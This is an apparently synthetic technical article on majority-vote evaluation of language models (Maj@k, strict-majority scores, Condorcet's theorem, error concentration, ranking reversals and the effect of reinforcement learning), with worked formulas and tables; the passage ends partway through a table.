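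Exact counting requires fixed groups of equivalent answers, which an inconsistent equivalence checker can't provide. When this happens on MATH, *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* regroups the answers within each subset. It uses every subset if there are at most 65,536, and otherwise a fixed selection of 16,384.

The exact method still works if the grouping is consistent but splits the correct answers into two groups, such as 11/2 and 5.5. The program runs the method once for each of these groups and adds the two probabilities of winning.

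### When a tool's Maj@k is a strict-majority score

Some evaluation tools use the names Maj@k and cons@k for the strict-majority score. The documentation for `maj_at_k` in Scorio, a Python package for scoring repeated samples, defines Maj@k as "strict-majority correctness over k samples". The developers call it a "binary-outcome proxy" for the voting scores in papers, for use when only correctness labels are available.

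Scorio has another function, `majority_vote`, which does choose the most common answer. It breaks ties in favor of the answer that appeared first and ignores answers it cannot parse. It returns the winning answer without grading it, so the user has to compare that answer with the answer key separately. Someone who wants a majority-vote score and picks the function named after that score will get the other measure.

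AISBench's *Accuracy Evaluation Scenarios*, the documentation of another testing tool, gives this formula for cons@k, where N is the number of problems and cᵢ the number of correct answers to problem i:

cons@k = (1/N) × Σ I(cᵢ > k/2)

I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, so this too is the strict-majority score, although the documentation describes the average as one that "reflects majority voting accuracy". In one of its examples, a model answers A, B and C, and A is correct. The formula gives 0, whereas a vote with random tie-breaking would give 1/3. AISBench also always uses all the stored answers, with n equal to k, so it computes one result per problem and does not average over subsets.

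Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can produce the strict-majority score by combining the results of a model's repeated attempts at each question, using a rule the tester chooses. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, "mode" takes the most common score, while "majority" takes the score held by more than half of the attempts and otherwise leaves the question unscored.

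Both rules combine grades, which the program assigns before any vote. Suppose the correct option is B and the model answers B, B, A, C and D. A vote over the answers would pick B, but "mode" marks the question wrong because three of the five answers were graded wrong. An example in the documentation applies "mode" to five attempts at GPQA, where such splits can easily occur.

The strict-majority score can fall well below Maj@k. Gui and colleagues compared the two scores, using nine votes, across 104 combinations of a recent reasoning model's configuration and a test. The strict-majority score was lower by a median of 5.78 points, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 3.49 to 8.72 points. If one paper reports Maj@k and another reports the strict-majority score, readers could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference between models.

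The gap varies with the task. For code-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, it was only 0.48 points on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions each have only one possible wrong answer. On Ruin Names, a multiple-choice task, the strict-majority score was 51.42% and the vote score was 76.63%.

Using the wrong score can make voting look harmful. On the Penguins task, Vicuna-13B had an averaged accuracy of 24.38%, a strict-majority score of 17.35% and a voting accuracy of 43.87%. A tester who mistook the strict-majority score for Maj@9 would conclude that voting lowered accuracy by 7 points, when it raised it by more than 19. Much of the gap between the strict-majority score and voting accuracy comes from invalid answers, which count against a strict majority but are left out of the vote.

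Even values of k make the mix-up easier to spot. In Scorio's example, a model gets 3 of 5 answers right on one problem and 4 of 5 on another. The function returns 0.7 for k = 1 but 0.45 for k = 2, because it then requires both answers to be correct. A vote with random tie-breaking would score 0.7 for both values of k.

Two small pools are enough to find out which rule a program follows. The correct answer is 7 in both:

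| Rule | 7, 7, 5, 5, 3 with k = 3 | 7, 7, 5, 3, 2 with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, ties worth 1/t | 0.433 | 1 |
| Most common answer, ties count as correct | 0.7 | 1 |
| Most common answer, ties count as wrong | 0.3 | 1 |
| Strict majority | 0.3 | 0 |

In the second pool, one answer wins outright with only two of the five votes, so the strict-majority score and a real vote give different results under any tie rule. There is no need to run the test on a program that accepts only right-or-wrong labels, because those labels don't show which wrong answers agree.

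## How the number of samples changes majority-vote accuracy

Drawing more samples makes averaged accuracy a more precise estimate of the same quantity, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Increasing k in Maj@k, however, changes the quantity being measured. In the toy case from the first section, where the correct answer has a probability of 0.45 and the two wrong answers have 0.40 and 0.15, the true Maj@k is 0.45 for one vote, 0.479 for three, about 0.67 for 64 and about 0.96 for 1,001.

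One model's Maj@8 therefore isn't comparable with another's Maj@64, even if large pools of stored answers make both estimates very precise.

### Two votes and three votes

Drawing a second sample doesn't change accuracy if the tester breaks ties at random. If each sampled answer is correct with probability p, both are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). The tie-break picks the correct answer in half of those split cases, so Maj@2 is p² + p(1 − p) = p, whatever the wrong answers are.

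*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proves that on questions with only two possible answers, majority voting with an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as with one vote fewer. For example, a fourth vote matters only if it turns a 2–1 result into a tie. The tie lowers the chance of a correct result from 1 to 1/2 if the correct answer was ahead, and raises it from 0 to 1/2 if it was behind. Both events have probability 3p²(1 − p)², where p is the accuracy of a single sample, so the two effects cancel. With more possible answers, adding a vote to make the number even can raise accuracy. If p is 0.4 and no two wrong answers ever agree, accuracy rises from 0.496 with three votes to 0.611 with four.

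Three is the smallest number of votes that can change accuracy, and its effect has a simple formula. Let S be the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong answers, which is the chance that two samples give the same wrong answer. The correct answer can score in two ways:

- At least two of the three answers are correct. This has probability 3p² − 2p³ and scores 1.
- One answer is correct, and the other two are wrong and differ from each other. This has probability 3p[(1 − p)² − S] and scores 1/3, because it is a three-way tie.

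Adding the two contributions gives

Maj@3 = 3p² − 2p³ + p[(1 − p)² − S] = p(1 + p − p² − S)

Three votes raise accuracy over a single answer by p[p(1 − p) − S], so they help exactly when p(1 − p) is greater than S. In the toy case, p(1 − p) is 0.2475 and S is 0.40² + 0.15² = 0.1825, so three votes raise accuracy by 0.029.

The formula shows how much error concentration matters. Suppose that a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time. The remaining 60% can be one repeated wrong answer, three equally likely wrong answers, or wrong answers that never agree:

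| Votes | One wrong answer | Three equally likely wrong answers | Wrong answers all different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.448 | 0.496 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.509 | 0.715 |
| 9 | 0.267 | 0.599 | 0.936 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If only one wrong answer is possible, S equals (1 − p)², and voting over three samples improves accuracy only if p is above 1/2. On a four-option question whose wrong options are equally likely, it improves accuracy if p is above 1/4, the accuracy of random guessing.

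Three votes always help if the correct answer is the modal answer, unless the model is already right every time. Each wrong answer then has a probability below p, and the wrong answers have a total probability of 1 − p, so S must be less than p(1 − p). Three votes can also help on some problems whose modal answer is wrong.

Two graded samples per problem are enough for a rough check of whether three votes are worth trying. By the formula, three votes can change accuracy on a problem by at most p(1 − p), which is half the chance that exactly one of two samples is correct. Liu applied this bound to yes-or-no tasks, including QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. Two samples from Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 differed in correctness on about 0.6% of the QNLI examples, so three votes could change its accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points. After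 allowing for sampling error, Liu put the largest possible gain at 0.46 points.

Three votes are guaranteed to raise average accuracy if, across pairs of samples, exactly one is correct more than twice as often as both are wrong. Liu proves this for two-option questions, and it carries over to questions with more answers because the vote does worst when all wrong samples give the same answer. Two settings that met the condition gained 3.22 and 4.65 points from three votes. Both used a temperature of 2, at which samples disagree more often.

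### The limit is the modal answer

As the number of samples k grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. The most likely answer's expected lead grows in proportion to k, while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of k, so the most likely answer almost always wins the vote once k is large enough. On a single problem, Maj@k therefore approaches 1 if the most likely answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. On a whole test, it approaches the share of problems whose most likely answer is correct.

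Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this share the modal ceiling. They point out that Pass@k can rise while Maj@k falls on the same problem. If the correct answer is possible but is not the model's most likely answer, drawing more samples increases the chance that it appears at least once but reduces the chance that it wins the vote.

One measurement of this effect used stored outputs from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that had answered each MATH-500 problem 256 times at a temperature of 0.8. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time. Majority-vote accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and changed little after that, while Pass@k reached 88%. So on about 215 of the 500 problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once but the vote selected a different one.

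They found the same pattern on GSM8K in a set of outputs that Brown and colleagues released in 2024, with 10,000 samples per problem:

| Model on GSM8K | Single sample | Vote, after levelling off | Pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The number of samples needed to get near the limit depends mainly on how far the most likely answer leads the runner-up. In the toy case the lead is 5 points, 0.45 against 0.40, and the vote needs roughly 900 samples to be right 95% of the time. If the runner-up had 0.20 and the remaining answers were scattered, about 25 samples would be enough.

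Bay and Yearick suggest stopping after roughly as many samples as the "effective number of answers", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Its median was about 13 on MATH-500. This may be a reasonable guide for a whole test, where most problems have a clear leading answer, but it can be far off for a single problem such as the toy case, whose effective number is only 2.6. They also derive a separate limit on how much one can learn about a model's average accuracy by sampling the same problems repeatedly.

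The limit also depends on the sampling settings. In the toy case, the limit is 1 at a temperature of 1 but 0 at a temperature of 0.5, where the most likely answer is wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on majority votes in 1785. Suppose an odd number of jurors, at least three, choose independently between two options, and each is right with the same probability p. If p is above 1/2, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 1 as the jury grows. If p is below 1/2, adding jurors lowers the majority's accuracy toward 0.

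Repeated samples from one model on one yes-or-no question fit this description well. With more than two possible answers, a p above 1/2 still ensures that majority-vote accuracy tends to 1 as the number of samples grows, because every other answer then has a probability below 1/2. But p can also be lower, as long as the correct answer is more likely than each of the others. This is the case in two of the three columns of the table for p = 0.4, where accuracy tends to 1. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the standard argument for p above 1/2 but adds that voting can work at p = 0.3 if the wrong answers are diverse.

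On real tests, the majority vote is often right on problems that the model usually gets wrong. In Bay and Yearick's MATH-500 data, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but majority-vote accuracy levelled off at 45%. More than half of the problems that the vote got right were therefore ones that the model usually got wrong. Applying the theorem's 1/2 threshold to this model would have predicted a voting accuracy of only 20%.

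The theorem also applies to a single question, so a model's average accuracy on a test can't be used as p. A model that averages 75% won't necessarily approach 100% with more votes. If it always solves three quarters of the problems and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, its score stays at 75% for every k. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives four other mixtures of two-option questions on which accuracy starts at 75%. With more votes, accuracy falls on one, rises slowly on another, rises and then falls on a third, and dips before passing its starting point on the fourth.

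### Does voting improve steadily with k?

Majority-vote accuracy does not always rise with the number of samples, either on single problems or on whole tests. This contradicts the usual view, which Roitman describes as a monotonic rise with diminishing returns after about 40 samples. The MATH-500 result does agree well with the diminishing returns.

On a single problem, accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.35, one wrong answer has 0.40, and the remaining 25% of samples all give different wrong answers. Accuracy rises from 0.35 with one vote to 0.374 with three and 0.430 with five, because some of the errors are scattered. With many votes, the scattered answers no longer matter and the leading wrong answer usually wins, so accuracy falls to about 0.28 with 101 votes and 0.03 with 1,001.

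This cannot happen on a two-option question, where accuracy moves in one direction only. A test made up of such questions can still rise and then fall, because it mixes questions that gain with questions that lose. Chen, a different author from the one who led the Codex work, gave this explanation with colleagues: Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, call a question easy if unlimited votes would get it right and hard if they would get it wrong. They simulated tests with two levels of difficulty. In one of their combinations, a single answer is correct 85% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. If 60% of the questions are easy, the scores are as follows:

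| Votes | Easy questions (%) | Hard questions (%) | Whole test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 40.0 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 93.9 | 35.2 | 70.4 |
| 5 | 97.3 | 31.7 | 71.1 |
| 9 | 99.4 | 26.7 | 70.3 |
| 17 | 99.97 | 19.9 | 67.9 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 60.0 |

Majority-vote accuracy peaks at five votes, then falls to 7 points below the accuracy of a single answer. Nearly all of the improvement on easy questions comes in the first few votes, while accuracy on hard questions keeps falling for much longer.

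The difference in speed comes from the formula for two extra votes. On a two-option question, going from an odd number k to k + 2 changes accuracy by

C(k, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m × (2p − 1), where m = (k + 1)/2

The last factor is positive if p is above 1/2 and negative if p is below it, so it determines whether accuracy on a question rises or falls. The middle factor shrinks as votes are added, and it shrinks most slowly when p is close to 1/2. The questions closest to 1/2 therefore determine which way the score moves at high k. Here the hard questions, at 0.40, are closer to 1/2 than the easy ones, at 0.85, so the score eventually falls. If the hard questions were far below 1/2 and the easy ones only just above it, the score could fall first and recover later. Liu constructs an example showing that, in theory, a test's mix of difficulties can make its score change direction infinitely often.

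For a two-level test whose score rises and then falls, Chen and colleagues also derive the best number of votes. If a is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the single-answer accuracies on easy and hard questions, it is approximately

2 × log[a(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the test in the table, this gives 5.2, which matches the peak at five votes. Real tests have questions with a range of difficulties, so the researchers fit a more flexible curve to results from a small number of graded questions.

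Voting accuracy also rose and then fell with a real model, GPT-3.5, as the number of votes increased. This happened both on high-school physics questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on 500 factual claims from AVeriTeC, where the model chose one of four verdicts for each claim. On one hard claim, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. By the three-vote formula, accuracy on that claim falls to about 31% with three votes, and it approaches 0 as more votes are added.

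### An average can rise while most problems get worse

Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a 64-vote majority with that of a single answer, both on average and on each problem. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Single answer | 64 votes | Problems on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
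| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.342 | 0.369 | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.273 | 0.313 | 65.7% |

Voting raised both averages even though it lowered accuracy on most of the problems. This can happen when the model rarely solves the problems that get worse, so their total loss is smaller than the total gain on problems whose most common answer is correct. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on seven problems whose most common answer is wrong, and 40% of the time on three whose most common answer is correct. With enough votes, accuracy falls to 0% on the seven and rises to 100% on the three, so the average goes from 26% to 30%.

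The two percentages in Bahuguna's study are close to what the modal-answer limit implies. Qwen's vote was wrong about 63% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on most problems with a wrong modal answer, and the rest include problems that the model never solved. A one-point drop also counts the same as a much larger one. The largest drops were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70 points. Voting is still slightly better for a question drawn at random from this test, but it is worse for questions that resemble the ones with a wrong modal answer.

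Qwen's average gain from voting came entirely from the 47 problems that Bahuguna used to form the hypotheses. Those problems were easier, and voting added about 11 points on them. On the other 151, which Bahuguna used to test the hypotheses, Qwen's accuracy was 0.3182 with one answer and 0.3179 with 64 votes. Llama's accuracy on the 151 rose from 0.2518 to 0.3046. Its single-answer accuracy is close to the 25% that blind guessing would give, however, so it is less surprising that its most frequent answer is wrong on many problems.

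Bahuguna also asked whether one could tell in advance which problems to vote on. With the answer key, choosing the best number of votes for each problem gave an accuracy of 0.486 for Qwen and 0.440 for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number of votes and to score the result. Without the key, agreement among the samples is the obvious sign. One rule was to draw eight samples, accept their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise vote over 64. It scored 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, practically the same as always using 64 votes, but reduced the average number of samples to 40 and 46, respectively.

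Agreement among a model's samples was a poor guide to correctness because the samples often agreed on a wrong answer. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples gave the same answer, that answer was correct on only 52.5% of the problems. For Llama, it was correct on 28.6%, a lower rate than on problems where its samples agreed less. These results come from one difficult test and two small non-reasoning models. Reasoning models may repeat the same wrong answer more or less often.

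### The size of the gain from more votes

The rises and falls are often small by the time k reaches the values that testers commonly use. Gui and colleagues calculated exactly how much accuracy changes from 9 votes to 17, which nearly doubles the number of samples a user has to pay for:

| Stored answers | Change from 9 to 17 votes (points) |
|---|---|
| SuperGPQA, four configurations of recent reasoning models | +0.19 to +0.56 |
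| GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 |
| GPQA Diamond, Llama-3-8B | +0.65 |
| Reasoning tasks, two older models | −0.22 to +3.33 |

The GPQA rows use Bahuguna's stored answers. Accuracy fell for only one of the 18 combinations of model and test, so a larger vote usually helped a little. The largest gain, 3.33 points, was for Vicuna-13B on Ruin Names, where many of its outputs were invalid. Extra samples help there partly because they supply more valid votes.

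On SuperGPQA, increasing the number of votes from one to nine raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy at medium reasoning effort by 0.29 points. Switching from medium to high effort at nine votes added about 2 points, though longer reasoning also takes more compute.

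## Why the two scores can rank models differently

Voting raises some models' accuracy more than others', so a model can score lower than another on Pass@1 but higher on Maj@k. In the first version of the DeepSeek-R1 report, OpenAI's o1-0912 and DeepSeek's R1-Zero ranked in opposite orders on the two scores, though each gap was only about one AIME problem out of 30 and could be due to chance. Rankings can also differ without sampling error, because the two scores depend on different features of a model's answer distribution.

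### A two-model example

Suppose that two models take a test of ten problems:

- Model A answers six problems correctly with probability 0.95 and the other four with probability 0.05. On each problem, its errors are always the same wrong answer.
- Model B answers all ten correctly with probability 0.45. On eight of them, its errors split over eleven wrong answers with a probability of 0.05 each. On the other two, it has a single wrong answer with a probability of 0.55.

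Model A's averaged accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and Model B's is 0.45. With more votes, the scores are as follows:

| Votes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 101 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Model A leads by 14 points on single answers and by about 7 with three votes. Model B is slightly ahead at four votes and leads by 18 points at nine. Model A is therefore the better choice for someone who will ask only once, and Model B for someone who can sample five or more answers.

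Model A answers six problems correctly almost every time, which raises its averaged accuracy. That consistency makes no difference with many votes, because the correct answer only has to be more common than any other. The correct answer is the most common one on six problems for Model A and eight for Model B, so their majority-vote accuracies approach 0.60 and 0.80 as votes are added. Model B's accuracy rises above 0.80 before falling back toward it, because on its other two problems the correct answer is nearly as common as the leading wrong one. With 25 votes, the majority is still right on those two problems about 31% of the time.

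### Why single-answer accuracy does not predict the gain

Averaged accuracy does not show whether a model gets the same problems right every time. Liu measures this with the correlation between the correctness of two sampled answers to the same problem. If μ is the averaged accuracy and ν is the probability that both answers are correct, the correlation is

ρ = (ν − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ))

The value of ρ is 1 if the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest, and 0 if it is equally likely to solve every problem. For Model A, ν is 0.5425 and ρ is about 0.80. For Model B, ρ is 0.

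A high correlation leaves voting little to change. Liu shows how large the effect can be with forecasts for two-option questions, using a standard statistical model of how difficulty varies between questions. The averaged accuracy is 70% in every row:

| Correlation | 3 votes (%) | 5 votes (%) | Limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77.2 | 81.3 | 96.3 |
| 0.20 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 82.0 |
| 0.50 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
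| 0.80 | 70.2 | 70.3 | 70.4 |

Liu tested three models on two yes-or-no tasks, QNLI and QQP. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions are duplicates. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest single-answer accuracy on both tasks, but majority voting over five answers never raised its accuracy by more than 0.17 points on QNLI or 0.04 on QQP.

Raising the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0 on QQP lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.23, and the gain from five votes rose from −0.06 to +2.57 points. Single-answer accuracy fell from 65.3% to 60.2%, so the higher temperature still had the lower score after five votes.

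Liu also found a reversal on 8,192 QNLI examples. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, trailed Llama 3.1-8B by 0.86 points with one answer but led by 0.37 with three votes and 1.04 with five. But Phi ran at a temperature of 2.0 and Llama at 0.2. When both ran at 0.2, Phi was already ahead with one answer. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the reversal to the models alone.

With more than two possible answers, the correlation alone doesn't predict the gain from voting, because it ignores which wrong answers occur. Model B is equally likely to get each of the ten problems right, but voting helps on eight and hurts on two.

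### Measured reversals on mathematics tests

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared greedy accuracy with Maj@5 for two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Google's Gemma-3-1B. They tested each model at 16-bit precision and with its weights compressed to 4 bits. The prompt contained one worked example, and they sampled the five answers at a temperature of 0.7.

| Test | Model | Greedy (%) | Maj@5 (%) | Fixed by the vote (%) | Broken by the vote (%) |
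|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen, 16-bit | 39.0 | 40.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| GSM8K | Gemma, 16-bit | 37.5 | 44.5 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K | Qwen, 4-bit | 20.5 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K | Gemma, 4-bit | 15.0 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen, 16-bit | 18.0 | 19.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| MATH-500 | Gemma, 16-bit | 22.5 | 28.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen, 4-bit | 12.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| MATH-500 | Gemma, 4-bit | 10.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

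The models' order changes between greedy accuracy and Maj@5 in two of the four comparisons. On GSM8K at 16 bits, Qwen leads by 1.5 points on greedy accuracy but trails by 4 on Maj@5. On MATH-500 at 4 bits, it leads by 2.5 points on greedy accuracy but trails by 2.5 on Maj@5.

Each row covers only the first 200 problems of the test, so a gap of 1.5 points is three problems and a gap of 2.5 is five. Yang and colleagues also drew only one set of samples. On GSM8K at 16 bits, Gemma gained 5.5 points more from voting than Qwen did, but the standard error of that difference is roughly 4 points if the two models' results are independent. With another 200 problems, or another five samples, Qwen might stay ahead after voting. The table gives an example of a reversal, but it is weak evidence that Gemma would overtake Qwen again.

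The baseline here is also greedy accuracy, so if sampling at temperature 0.7 lowers a small model's accuracy, majority voting must make up that loss before it shows a gain.

### Problems that the vote fixes and breaks

The last two columns of the table split the gain into two parts. The vote fixes a problem if the greedy answer was wrong and the majority answer is right, and it breaks a problem in the opposite case. On all the other problems, the score stays the same, so

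Maj@5 − greedy accuracy = share fixed − share broken

On GSM8K at 16 bits, voting corrected 24 wrong answers for Qwen and 22 for Gemma. But it also made 21 of Qwen's correct answers wrong, compared with only 8 of Gemma's, which is mainly why their gains differed. Qwen's net gain was 1.5 points, although voting changed the result on 45 of the 200 problems.

Yang and colleagues examined the sampled answers to see why Qwen lost more. Across both tests at 16 bits, Qwen gave an average of 3.8 different answers in five attempts, and the winning answer had 42% of the votes. Gemma gave an average of 3.0 different answers, and its winning answer had 58%. Across the four model versions, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes on 80% to 90% of the broken problems. On 42% to 67% of these problems, the correct answer was among the five but lost the vote.

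Votes among only five answers often end in ties. Yang and colleagues broke ties by the total log-probability of the texts, which tends to favour short solutions, so the tie rule may have decided some of the cases where voting did harm. They argue that more samples are not the obvious remedy, because much of the harm arises in combining the answers. But if the model's most common answer is correct and loses a five-answer vote by chance, more samples will usually correct the result. Yang and colleagues also expect larger votes to do harm on fewer problems, but they tested only k = 5, so the evidence doesn't settle the question.

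Some fixes and breaks are also pure chance. Suppose a model's five-answer vote is right half the time on a problem. If the vote is run twice, one result will be right and the other wrong half the time, even though the model hasn't changed. Over many problems, such changes inflate the shares of both fixes and breaks but cancel in the difference between them. A break rate of 10.5% therefore doesn't mean that voting systematically worsens results on 10.5% of problems. Repeating the vote on fresh samples would show which problems it breaks consistently.

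The same caution applies to the best possible combination of the two methods, in which someone with the answer key chooses between the greedy answer and the vote on each problem. Its accuracy equals greedy accuracy plus the share of problems that voting fixes. For the 4-bit Qwen model on MATH-500, this is 16.5%, compared with 9.5% for always voting. The difference is the break rate, so it is affected by the same lucky and unlucky votes.

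### Reasoning models repeat their mistakes more often

Two models with the same average accuracy can gain different amounts from voting if one repeats the same wrong answers more often. Reasoning training might cause such repetition, but comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate that effect, because the two usually also differ in size and training data.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can answer with the same weights either with or without a long chain of reasoning. Althoubi drew eight answers per problem from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, at the same temperature. The tests included 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and 300 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

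The measure of error concentration is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, it is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if the wrong answers are 3, 3, 3, 8 and 9, C is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. Althoubi averaged C over the problems with at least two wrong answers:

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
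|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Turning reasoning on raised the figure in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. On the open-ended tests, it also cut the number of different answers to 43–65% of the number without reasoning.

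Reasoning leaves fewer problems with errors, and those that remain may be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. To test whether this explains the effect, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The figure rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124, so the change in problems explains little of the effect. The individual differences are imprecise, and four of the original ten have confidence intervals that include zero. All ten also come from two sets of weights in one model family, so their consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any one difference.

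Under the three-vote formula, this concentration would reduce the gain from voting if nothing else changed. On a problem that a model gets right 40% of the time, three votes would add about 4.1 percentage points at the 8B model's MATH-500 figure without reasoning (0.379) and about 2.3 at its figure with reasoning (0.509).

But reasoning also makes the model right more often, so the choice among wrong answers matters on fewer problems. Althoubi found that the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it, and the share fell in all ten comparisons. On problems that a model mostly got right, the vote chose a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time.

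On the remaining problems with at least one correct sample, the majority answer was correct 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the other models. This fits the idea that concentrated errors make voting less accurate, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Althoubi also suggests that concentrated errors explain why Bahuguna found agreement among samples to be a poor guide to correctness. Concentrated errors may be part of the reason, but a reasoning mode can't have contributed, since neither of Bahuguna's two models had one.

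### Gains near the ceiling

On MATH-500, taking a majority vote over eight answers instead of scoring a single answer raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four models without reasoning. The reasoning group consisted of two Qwen3 models in reasoning mode and two Olmo-3-Think models from the Allen Institute for AI. The other group consisted of the same two Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off and two Gemma-3 models.

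It is tempting to conclude that voting works three times as well without reasoning. But the reasoning models started at 94.8% to 96.4%, so none of them could have gained more than 5.2 points. The others started at 84.4% to 90.2% and had roughly three times as much room to improve. Althoubi corrects for this by dividing the gain by the available headroom:

share of headroom captured = (Maj@8 − single-answer accuracy) / (1 − single-answer accuracy)

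| Models on MATH-500 | One answer (%) | Maj@8 (%) | Gain (points) | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 94.8 | 96.4 | 1.6 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 84.4 | 89.4 | 5.0 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 95.8 | 97.0 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 85.4 | 89.8 | 4.4 | 0.30 |
| Four reasoning models, average | | | 1.1 | 0.250 |
| Four other models, average | | | 3.5 | 0.249 |

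Both groups captured a quarter of their headroom, so the threefold difference in raw gains reflects their different starting points. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the individual models ranged from 0.17 to 0.32. The match also holds only on MATH-500, which Althoubi calls the in-domain test because the study fitted its confidence measures on it. On the other four tests together, the reasoning models captured 0.163 of their headroom and the other models captured 0.091.

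The correction is limited because more votes can't gain any of the headroom on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong. A low share may therefore mean that the model's errors are concentrated, or that its remaining problems are much too hard for it. The share is still a better basis for comparison than the raw gain when two models start at very different levels.

### What reinforcement learning does to each score

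Reinforcement learning can change the gap between the two scores even if the model learns nothing new. Suppose training did nothing except move all the probability on each problem to the answer that was already most common. Pass@1 would rise to the limit of Maj@k, which would not change. Model B's Pass@1 would rise from 0.45 to 0.80, and its accuracy with unlimited votes would stay at 0.80. Its Pass@k for large k would fall from nearly 1 to 0.80, because it would no longer produce the correct answer to the two problems where its most common answer is wrong. Researchers call this sharpening.

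DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, reported that reinforcement learning raised Maj@k but not Pass@k, and attributed this to training making correct answers more likely among those the model could already produce. This is consistent with sharpening, which can still raise Maj@k toward its limit at an ordinary number of votes.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report all three kinds of score for GRPO and for evolution strategies. Evolution strategies make random changes to a model's weights, test the changed copies and move the weights toward the changes that did best. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and tested it on six tasks, including GSM8K, GPQA and programming. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on harder mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

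| Model and training | Averaged accuracy (%) | Maj@32 (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 60.1 | 66.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 61.0 | 65.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, evolution strategies | 59.6 | 66.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, no further training | 47.7 | 61.7 | 77.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, GRPO | 52.9 | 64.8 | 78.0 |
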